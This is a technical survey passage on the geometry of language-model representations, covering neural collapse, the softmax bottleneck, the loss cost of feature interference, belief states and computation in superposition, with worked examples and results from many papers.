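*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives the arrangement of the vectors from the training text alone. It replaces the transformer with one freely adjustable hidden vector for each distinct context and adds a small penalty on the size of all the vectors. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the logits split into two parts.

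The first part is finite and sets the odds among the tokens that do follow a context. If "cats" follows "I like" 70 per cent of the time and "dogs" follows it 30 per cent, the difference between their logits is 0.85. The second part separates these tokens from those that never follow the context. It grows without limit, because pushing the probability of an impossible token closer to zero always lowers the loss. It therefore comes to dominate the directions of the vectors, and it depends only on which tokens can follow, not on how often they do. As a result, two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up with hidden vectors pointing the same way, even if "cats" is more likely after one and "dogs" after the other.

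The overlaps can be approximated by recording which tokens (rows) can follow which contexts (columns) as ones and zeros, then subtracting each column's average. For example, if the vocabulary is "cats", "dogs", "red" and "blue", either animal can follow "I fed the", either colour can follow "I painted it", and only "dogs" can follow "Barking comes from". The adjusted entries are (0.5, −0.5, −0.25) for "cats", (0.5, −0.5, 0.75) for "dogs" and (−0.5, 0.5, −0.25) for each colour. The predicted overlap is 0.40 between "cats" and "dogs", −0.78 between "cats" and "red", and 1 between "red" and "blue", which occur in exactly the same contexts.

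The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, so none of this overlap comes from a shortage of dimensions. A positive overlap between two unembedding rows may just reflect their tokens occurring in the same contexts. Counting all overlap as interference, as the toy model suggests, will overestimate how much superposition the matrix contains.

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens, a width of 128 and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy, and the pattern of overlaps resembled the prediction. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 short stories gave a similar result. Production language models have far more tokens than dimensions, and their training stops while the loss is still well above the entropy, so these tests don't show that the result holds at that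 scale.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion through a different theorem. In its model, the distance between two token vectors increases with the difference between the distributions of contexts in which the tokens appear, measured by Hellinger distance. The match to the real text is close if the prediction error is small and the tokens are frequent, so the theorem is least informative about rare tokens.

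In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) decompose the same table of ones and zeros into its main patterns of variation, called singular vectors, and argue that models learn stronger patterns sooner. In a small artificial text about organisms, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Unlike the toy model's importance weights, this ranking comes from how widely a distinction affects which tokens can follow which contexts. But their argument about learning order relies on a solution for squared error, so it doesn't yet show that cross-entropy gives the same order.

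### Neural collapse in language models

The theory just described depends on contexts that recur with different next tokens. Long contexts almost never recur, so in practice each one comes with a single next token. Researchers have found a very regular geometry, called neural collapse, in classifiers whose training examples each have one correct label. All the hidden vectors for a class converge to one point, the class averages spread out as a simplex (like the triangle and tetrahedron in the toy model), and each output row lines up with its class average.

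*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for this pattern: at most one more class than the width, equally common classes, no ambiguous examples, and training well past zero errors. Language modelling breaks all four. Wu and Papyan trained a large set of small transformers on children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens and widths from 64 to 1,024. As the models grew, the average hidden vectors for different next tokens spread more evenly over a sphere, although they could not form a simplex. The alignment between each token's average and its own row did not improve with scale. The expansion by Liu and colleagues starts from perfect alignment, so this result counts against applying its constants to real models.

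Theory supports an even spread when there are many classes. As rows get longer, the rival with the largest overlap dominates the sum in the loss, so moving the closest rivals apart reduces the loss most. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) study freely adjustable vectors of fixed length. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, the best arrangement maximizes the smallest margin between any one class and the rest.

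Some of the evidence for neural collapse in language models is an artifact of how researchers compare class averages. They usually subtract the overall average first, which makes the resulting vectors sum to zero. If K such vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(K − 1), the value for a simplex, whether or not training has arranged them that way. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves this identity and withdraws earlier claims that relied on the average. The spread of the cosines around their average is still informative.

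Abrahao then measured how far 14 language models are from collapse. In 13 of them, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance in hidden vectors near the output was within groups of vectors that preceded the same next token. The exception was GPT-2 XL, which had a share of 69 per cent and whose geometry was also unusual in other respects. The share did not consistently rise or fall with model size, although the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

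There is a reason why this variance can't disappear. Take a category that contains only "cats" and "dogs". The model's choice between them depends on h only through its dot product with u, the difference between their rows. If the right choice varies with the context, that dot product must vary too, so the hidden vectors have to spread out along u. Abrahao proves that

D ≥ 16·q̄(1 − q̄)·I/R²

where D is the average squared distance of the hidden vectors from their mean, q̄ is the average probability of "cats" when the choice is between these two, R is an upper limit on the length of u, and I is how much information the hidden vector carries about the choice. Longer rows lower the minimum, since a smaller movement of h is then enough to change the choice. The proof covers only categories of two tokens.

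In 286 pairs of tokens from four models, the typical variance in the logit difference was 21 times the minimum set by the bound, so the bound explains why there must be some spread but not how much. The amount is still related to how much information context provides. When Abrahao grouped tokens by part of speech, the groups in which context mattered most for the choice in one model tended to have the most widely spread token averages in another.

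Training on contexts with only one correct answer doesn't immediately erase shared meaning, either. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages of this kind. In one, each answer combined a colour and a shape. Early in training, hidden vectors for red circles and red squares were more alike than those for red circles and blue squares. With enough training and capacity, this similarity faded and the vectors for different answers became almost equally far apart. Pythia's checkpoints show only part of this pattern. In Abrahao's measurements, the share of variance between broad categories of token peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7 per cent by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

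### The softmax bottleneck

The width of the hidden vector also limits which combinations of predictions a model can make. The model's logits form a table with one row for every context and one column for every token. Each entry is the dot product of two vectors of m numbers, so the table's rank is at most m, which means every row is a weighted sum of the same m rows. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above m + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context.

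Even under this limit, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired accuracy, however large the vocabulary, as Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation*. For example, when there is one right answer, 50,000 rows of equal length can be spaced evenly around a circle, with h pointing along the right token's row. That token then has the highest logit, and lengthening the vectors increases its lead. But the vectors must be very long. Neighbouring rows have a cosine similarity of about 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁹, so a lead of 5 requires s, the product of the lengths of h and a row, to be about 600 million. With more dimensions, vectors of ordinary length can produce the same lead.

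Predicting natural text may not require a very high rank. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fitted a table of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, to the next-token frequencies observed for a sample of contexts. The table matched those frequencies far better than the largest trained models did. It is not known whether this would hold for many more contexts. However, *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) fitted rank-limited output layers to existing models and found that performance began to suffer when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

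Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck also makes models harder to train. They trained eight models with the same transformer layers but limited the rank of the output layer to values from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times sooner. That experiment can't separate what a model can express from what it can learn, so they also used a trivial language in which each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A model of width 576 can represent this language at any vocabulary size, but with 131,072 symbols it didn't train properly at any learning rate they tried.

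Their explanation concerns the gradient, which starts as one number per token, qₖ − yₖ. The unembedding matrix reduces these numbers to a sum in only m dimensions, Σₖ(qₖ − yₖ)wₖ, which reaches the hidden vector and is all that the earlier layers learn from. Across five model families, 95 to 99 per cent of the original gradient's length lay in directions that the matrix discards. Because perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem, the surviving part has between 14 and 31 per cent of the original length. A random matrix would keep about √(m/V), or 18 per cent for a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000. The trained matrices therefore pass on roughly as much of the gradient as random ones would.

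## What pushes features apart inside a deep transformer?

The toy autoencoder penalizes every false reading directly, and at a language model's output layer every overlap between rows changes a logit. A feature in a middle layer has no target or logit of its own. Its overlaps with other features affect the loss only through what later layers do with them, so the same overlap can raise the loss on one sentence but not on another.

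### From a disturbance to the loss

Let h be the residual-stream vector at one position after some middle layer, and let δ be a small disturbance to it, such as the component of one active feature along another's direction. The later layers, including the final normalization, turn h into the final hidden vector. Their Jacobian J contains the derivative of each coordinate of that final vector with respect to each coordinate of h, so δ changes the final vector by about Jδ. The unembedding matrix U, which has one row per token, maps this change to a vector of logit changes, a = UJδ.

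Expanding the cross-entropy to second order in these changes gives

ΔL ≈ Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)aₖ + ½[Σₖ pₖaₖ² − (Σₖ pₖaₖ)²]

where pₖ is the predicted probability of token k (written qₖ in the previous section) and yₖ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. The square brackets contain the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In matrix notation this variance is aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)a, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ is the table of all products pⱼpₖ. Substituting a = UJδ turns the second-order cost into

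½ δᵀJᵀUᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)UJδ

or ½ δᵀKδ for short. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, derive the same matrix K and call it the pullback Fisher operator.

For any single next token, the first-order term is usually the larger one. Suppose "cats" and "dogs" each have a probability of 0.5, and a disturbance raises the logit of "cats" by 0.2. The loss falls by 0.095 if "cats" comes next and rises by 0.105 if "dogs" does. If each follows half the time, the average rise is 0.005, which is half the variance of the logit changes. The first-order term cancels on average whenever the model is calibrated, meaning that each token follows the context as often as the model predicts. Calibration over the whole text isn't quite enough, because some of the first-order term remains if the disturbance tends to occur in contexts where the model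 is overconfident.

The formula also treats J as fixed, although the disturbance can change how later layers respond. The exact second derivative contains another term, Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)Hₖ, where Hₖ is the curvature of logit k as a function of h. The weights pₖ − yₖ are prediction errors, so this term too averages to zero for a calibrated model. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that it is at most M√(2ε), where M is an upper bound on the curvature of the logits and ε is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target distribution and the prediction, a measure of how far apart the two are. The formula also omits third-order and higher terms, which matter once a disturbance is large enough to switch neurons on or off or to redirect attention.

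Mudarisov and colleagues tested the approximation by adding random disturbances to the middle layers of open language models. For the loss on the actual next token, the first-order term alone predicted the change about as well as both terms together, and the second-order term alone did much worse. When they instead measured the KL divergence from the model's undisturbed prediction, which amounts to averaging over next tokens drawn from that prediction, the second-order term predicted the change well for disturbances of moderate size. The formula therefore describes the average pressure on a feature over many tokens much better than the pressure from any one token.

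### Importance that depends on the context

Suppose feature B is active with strength x, and its direction has an overlap of c with the direction v of feature A. B's vector then has a component of length cx along v. If later layers treat that component as a sign of A, it acts as a disturbance δ = cxv and costs

½ vᵀKv · (cx)²

In the toy autoencoder, the same false reading adds I(cx)² to the loss, where I is A's fixed importance. In the transformer, ½ vᵀKv replaces I, and it varies with context because p and J do. Only contexts in which B is active matter for this overlap. A feature of French grammar can therefore overlap with a feature of computer code while adding little to the loss, if predictions within code don't depend on French grammar.

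Suppose a feature for texts about the sea is active with strength 1, and its overlap with a feature for plural subjects is 0.1. One unit along the plural direction raises the logit of "are" by 3 and lowers that of "is" by 3. The sea feature therefore raises the logit of "are" by 0.3 and lowers that of "is" by 0.3, even when the subject is singular.

| Context | Probability of "is" | Probability of "are" | Equivalent toy importance | Cost of the overlap |
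|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sheep on the pier" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| "The boat on the pier" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.0035 |
| "The pier was full of" | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.000045 |

The harm from interference varies a thousandfold across the rows, even though the overlap and the later layers are the same in each. It can also be exactly zero. Suppose the later layers read the plural feature through a neuron that computes ReLU(reading − 0.5). A false reading of 0.1 leaves the neuron off, so nothing reaches the logits, while a true reading of 1 turns it on. The toy autoencoder's negative bias also filters out small false readings, but a transformer can repeat this filtering in every block.

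In a deep transformer, training can reduce the loss caused by overlapping features without moving them apart, by making later layers less sensitive to the false component that the overlap creates. The toy autoencoder has no later layers that could do this.

In ten open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, Mudarisov and colleagues compared equal-length disturbances along the most sensitive directions of K and perpendicular to them. Disturbances along the sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the width. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that the part of the residual stream that the unembedding can read has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on narrowly constrained prompts. Different contexts can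 make different directions sensitive, so neither result means that a model uses only a few dimensions overall.

Unequal importance should also make features spread out unevenly, because a feature that many predictions depend on needs more protection from interference. Borobia and colleagues found such unevenness in 40 published matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and 16 output matrices of feedforward layers. Under its best linear readout, each matrix had more interference than a matrix of random directions with the same shape, and 0.6 to 20 per cent more than the theoretical minimum. For SAEs fitted to a randomly initialized copy of a model, the excess over the minimum was only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, so most of the excess comes from what the model learned. Differences in how often features occur could produce the same pattern.

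### Features that later positions read

Attention carries information from the vector at one position to later positions, so a disturbance δ to that vector also affects later predictions. It increases the total loss by ½ Σₜ δᵀKₜδ, where t runs from the disturbed position onwards and Kₜ is the matrix for the prediction at position t. Corrupting a feature can therefore increase the loss considerably even if the feature contributes nothing to predicting the next token.

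Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient by the route it takes to a feature. One part comes from the prediction at the feature's own position. Another part, which they call pre-caching, comes back through attention from later positions. The rest never passes through the feature's position and arises because the model uses the same weights at every position. A circuit learned at positions where a feature is useful will therefore also compute the feature at positions where it isn't.

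One experiment measured the effect of pre-caching by training small transformers on children's stories while blocking the gradient from later positions. The loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training. Linear probes (simple regressions from activations to a property) recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so the missing signal mattered for something other than simple syntax. Part of the gap in loss probably reflects circuits that need two layers of attention, since the models trained without pre-caching failed completely on a toy task that required such a circuit.

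They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where they could tell exactly which features were useless for the next token because some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Probes recovered the contents of these squares less accurately than those of the others, but better than chance. For the useless squares, the estimated contribution of the direct route was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.69 to 2.74. The intervals for pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and shared weights (2.93 to 9.91) were entirely above zero.

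The second-order formula has no term for the shared-weights route. Shared weights can put a feature at a position where corrupting it wouldn't increase the loss, so finding a feature there isn't evidence that any prediction depends on it.

### What a predictor remembers

Researchers can work out in advance what an ideal predictor of some artificial languages has to remember. In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes at each step and influences the next symbol. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

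A simple process repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who has seen only "10" knows that the next digit is not random, but it is equally likely to be the cycle's fixed 0 or its fixed 1, depending on where in the cycle the sequence began. The observer's belief states in these two cases both give 0 and 1 a probability of one half for the next digit, but they imply different predictions for the digits after it, so an observer who merged them would make worse predictions later.

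In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers of width 64 on such processes. One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the final residual-stream vectors to the belief states reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

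Their other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The combined activations of all layers contained the full pattern, though no single layer did. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). The final layer could discard distinctions that no longer affected its prediction.

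These models had 64 dimensions for belief states that need two or four, so they could keep everything without superposition. An informal follow-up in 2026 examined what happens to information that is no longer useful. Its sequences contained a random "coin" that influenced the symbols for a time and then became irrelevant. The residual stream still carried the coin's value afterwards. Erasing the value at that point made no difference to the predictions, but erasing it while the coin still mattered raised the loss sharply. When there was only one outdated coin, narrowing the residual stream didn't remove it, perhaps because attention could recover it from the context. When there were several, narrower models lost the oldest first. As in the toy autoencoder, features disappeared only when space was short. But every outdated coin had an importance of zero, so the toy model doesn't explain why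 the oldest disappeared first.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the belief states of natural language would need far more dimensions than a transformer has, so a language model must compress them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers tend to represent independent parts of a process in separate, perpendicular subspaces, even when representing every combination would be more faithful. Tracking five independent three-state processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while a distribution over all 243 combinations of their states takes 242.

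Belief states also appear in large language models that have never trained on these processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Late in the sequences, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. High values alone are weak evidence, because the probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range structure in three of the four families of processes. For most processes, though, they scored higher still on the real sequences, which is stronger evidence.

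Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one. When they did this in roughly the last third of the layers, the predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, while a random belief had no such effect. Changes made in early layers often didn't last, and later layers seemed to restore the original predictions, except in the two Gemma models. The input letters were still available, so later layers may have recomputed the original belief from them. Either way, interference that later layers overwrite has little effect on the model's predictions.

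### Error correction by later layers

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether later layers treat feature directions differently from other directions. Language models barely respond to small disturbances in an early layer, but their response rises quickly once the disturbance passes a certain size. If a network removes interference while preserving real features, that rise should begin at a smaller disturbance along one feature's direction than along a mixture of two features.

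They rotated the residual-stream vector at layer 2 of the model Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, and measured how far the vector near the output moved. They recorded the disturbance needed to reach a set threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. If u and v are the amounts along each direction that reach the threshold together, and u₀ and v₀ are the amounts needed alone, the results fit

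(u/u₀)^β + (v/v₀)^β = 1

With β = 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters once each direction is scaled by its own threshold. With a larger β, a disturbance that mixes directions has to be larger than one along a single direction to have the same effect. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, it has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/β), which is always less than √2 (about 1.41).

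Some of their candidate features were contrastive directions, which are average differences between paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from an SAE or from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large downstream effects. The last column applies the factor above to the mean exponent.

| Type of direction | Mean β | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
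|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random pairs of prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The differences between random pairs are the strictest control, because they share the statistics of real activations and lack only a common concept. The contrastive result held in five other models, and β fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidates. The effect is consistent but small, though its size may be underestimated because the candidates are only guesses at the model's features. In a small denoising network with known features, β was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity with them was about 0.8.

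This result shows a limit of the second-order formula. The cost ½ δᵀKδ is quadratic, which corresponds to β = 2, and K has at most m independent directions of sensitivity, so it can't single out each feature when there are many more than m. If later layers protect features individually, they do so through the higher-order terms that the derivation leaves out.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that later layers might instead push any unusual activation back towards the typical range, without responding to features as such. Their early attempts to find features by searching for a high β also turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. The test can also give a negative result. In a later post, *Francisco Ferreira da Silva’s Shortform*, Ferreira da Silva reports applying it in Qwen3.6-27B to "J-lens" directions, which come from an Anthropic paper. The two researchers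 concluded that error correction did not favour those directions.

### Why features might be directions at all

So far we have assumed that each feature has a direction v, but next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly but doesn't represent its belief states linearly. If trained models do represent them linearly, training must favour that solution.

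Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model of text. Each text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts, and each full combination of concepts corresponds to exactly one next token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so "king" or "queen" may follow. Every kind of context has a freely adjustable vector f, every token has a freely adjustable vector g, and the logit is their dot product. Therefore

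(g(king) − g(queen)) · f = ln[P(king)/P(queen)]

Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, as they would be if the concepts were independent. Then "king" − "queen" and "man" − "woman" have the same dot product with the vector f of every such context, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these vectors. Within the space these vectors span, gender is a single direction. The condition is demanding because it also covers the odds of "man" against "woman" after a sentence about royalty, where the data barely constrain those odds.

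The same equation implies that unrelated concepts are perpendicular. If determining the tense of a sentence doesn't change the odds of "king" against "queen", the resulting change in f must be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for the two words.

Jiang and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on matching odds. When a context settles gender, tokens of the wrong gender can't follow, so training keeps lowering their logits. With the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent on this part of the problem turns all the male–female differences towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. If the context vectors are trained too, and the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, the difference between the two context vectors also lines up with that direction. The proof replaces the full loss with a sum of exponentials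 for a single concept and includes no transformer layers.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions, the token differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more, even with random dependencies between the concepts. Representations remained reasonably linear when there were fewer dimensions than concepts. In LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept were noticeably aligned and differences for separate concepts were nearly perpendicular, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations. All of these vectors belong to the model's output, where the model takes the dot product of f and g. Middle layers have no such equation, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that later layers preserve the directions they receive.

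## Does a model of storage also explain computation?

The toy autoencoder explains how a layer can hold many features, but a transformer also has to compute new ones. In "New York", for example, some layer has to combine "New" with "York" before the model can treat the pair as a city. The toy is trained to reproduce its input, and its ReLU only removes errors from the copy. Its results therefore don't show how many new features a layer could compute from the ones it holds.

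*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes representational superposition, where overlap between features only helps to pass information through a bottleneck, from computation in superposition, where it helps with the task itself. The usual test for computation in superposition is whether a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

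### Why combining features is harder than storing them

Suppose the household wants a light to come on when milk and eggs have both run out. On the round board, that pair of shortages puts the pin 0.62 of the way along the bread arrow. A neuron controlling the light computes a weighted sum of the pin's two coordinates and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Because the pin is between the centre (nothing missing) and the tip of the bread arrow (only bread missing), the sum is between its values at those two points. So any neuron that fires when milk and eggs are missing also fires when only bread is missing or when nothing is. The board correctly records any shortage that occurs alone, but no single neuron can compute this AND from it.

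A toy autoencoder can store two features in one dimension with little loss if they are rarely active together, because errors arise only when both are active. The AND of the two features is nonzero only in those same cases, so a code can store features with low loss and still be useless for combining them.

In theory too, computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. If few features are active at once, the width needed to store n of them grows only as log n. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing n chosen ANDs takes at least about √(n log n) neurons, and built a network that comes close to this limit. The lower bound comes from counting parameters. A design that can compute any list of n ANDs in any order needs enough parameters to specify the order, which takes about 18 million bits for a million ANDs.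 A layer of m neurons reading m numbers has m² weights, so the m required grows roughly as the square root of the number of bits.

As Shi and colleagues point out, this limit applies to a design that must cover every possible list, and one particular function may need far less. Hänni and colleagues, for instance, compute every pairwise AND of n features by connecting each neuron to a random subset of them, with a bias that keeps the neuron off unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read one AND, they average the neurons connected to both of its features. The number of neurons grows only as (log n)^8, but for a million features that is about 25 billion neurons before any constant factor, so the result has little bearing on layers of realistic size. They also show that suitable random layers already make all the ANDs readable, so finding an AND with a probe is weak evidence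 that training put it there.

Elhage and colleagues trained one toy model to compute the absolute value of each sparse input. Separate circuits would need two ReLU neurons per feature, but the trained network shared neurons among features. When one neuron wrongly raised an output, another pushed it below zero, and a ReLU at the output set the negative result to zero. Newgas (2025) objects in *Compressed Computation* that the computation in such set-ups is largely trivial, and that a hidden layer narrower than the input makes it hard to tell what kind of compression is occurring.

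### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts, using a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. The network takes 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and has a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons. It was trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ, minimizing squared error. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a residual stream of width 1,000. The neurons read from that stream and add their results to it, and the transpose of the same matrix maps the stream to the outputs.

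The naive baseline gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its squared error averages 1/3 over positive inputs and zero over negative ones, or 1/6 overall. The average over all 100 features is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network beat this baseline, and each of its neurons helped compute several functions. Braun and colleagues hesitated to call this "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should, so they named it "compressed computation."

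Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the residual stream had changed the task. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so reading the stream returns each input plus a little of the other 99. To reach the target, the neurons had to correct for this as well. Their real task was

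y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. It also disappeared immediately when they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing. Increasing the standard deviation of the random values in M lowered the loss further until about 0.03, after which the loss rose again. This strongly suggests that the advantage came from the mixing, though Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. The 0.083 baseline also applies strictly only to the task without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that also beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network, and they don't fully explain the mechanism.

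Linear algebra helps explain the surprising result that the messier target is easier. Suppose one input is active at strength 1, and write the network's outputs for each of the 100 possible inputs as the columns of a table. Without mixing, the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every column has to pass through 50 neurons, so the network's table has rank at most 50, and its total squared error from the ideal is at least 50. The naive solution, which gets 50 functions right and ignores the other 50, has an error of exactly 50, so no network of this kind can beat it under squared error on inputs with one active feature.

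Mixing changes the ideal table to I + M, in which some combinations of features count for more than others. The network can keep the 50 largest and lose less than it would if all combinations counted equally. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the weights lay mostly along the top 50 singular vectors of I + M.

The same argument explains why squared error was enough to produce superposition in the original toy autoencoder. That model's output ReLU removes negative errors without adding to the loss. The compressed-computation network has ReLUs only in the middle, so it does no better than a linear autoencoder when a single input is active.

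### What changes with the fourth power

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the model to minimize the average fourth power of the error instead of the square. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2 per cent of the time. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier papers.

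They measured how evenly the error was spread across the 100 features using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the features' mean squared errors divided by their average. The coefficient is 0 if all features have the same error, and 1 if half have no error and the other half share the same error. Under squared error it was 0.999, almost exactly the value for the naive solution. Under every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it barely changed across ten random seeds.

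An even spread could still mean that the network did everything equally badly, so its loss needs to be compared with baselines. The naive solution was about 28 times worse than the trained network on the fourth-power loss, and a random network was 56 times worse. The naive solution was still 26 times worse after adding a constant output for the features it ignored.

In the trained network, each feature switches on its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. The output weights roughly undo this encoding. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output became the largest in every pair they tested. A version with the same sets but only three adjustable numbers came within 13 per cent of the trained network's loss.

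The exponent matters because sharing neurons produces many small errors, whereas ignoring features produces a few large ones. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, a linear readout that outputs each feature at full strength must leak about 0.1 (root mean square) into each of the other 99 outputs. Shrinking the outputs reduces the leaks but also understates the active feature. The table shows the average loss when one feature is active at strength 1, assuming all leaks are equal.

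| Solution | Error on the active feature | Error on each other output | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep half, ignore half | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share, outputs at 50% strength | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Share, outputs at 82% strength | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.006 |
| Share, outputs at full strength | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

Under squared error, sharing can do no better than ignoring half the features. Under fourth-power error, sharing does much better, and the best output strength is about 82 per cent. The trained network's outputs had a strength of about 81 per cent. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because real leaks are unequal, which would lower the best strength somewhat.

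In theory, the width needed to compute from a superposed code also depends on how errors are counted. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives how wide a random code must be for threshold units, one per pair, to compute every pairwise AND of n on-off features when E are active. If the average number of wrong answers must approach zero, the width is about 16·E·log n with a fixed threshold and 4·E·log n with the best threshold. If all the answers must be right with a probability approaching 1, the constants are 8 and 2. The criteria differ because one unusually bad reading spoils many ANDs at once, so rare failures can keep the average high even when nearly every trial is perfect. These constants hold only when E is tiny compared with n. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the paper's fuller formulas give widths between about 8,000 and 10,500, so the largest is about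 1.3 times the smallest rather than eight times.

### Four hundred networks

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on the compressed-computation task, varying the loss, width, number of features and sparsity. They again compared each network's interference with the theoretical minimum, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

They also calculated a recovery limit, which depends on how many on-off features can be active before at least one feature can no longer be read by any weighted sum and threshold. A limit of 4.49 means every feature is readable when up to four are active, but at least one is not when five are active. The table covers the networks with twice as many features as neurons.

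| Width m | Interference ÷ minimum: squared | Fourth power | Untrained | Recovery limit: squared | Fourth power | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
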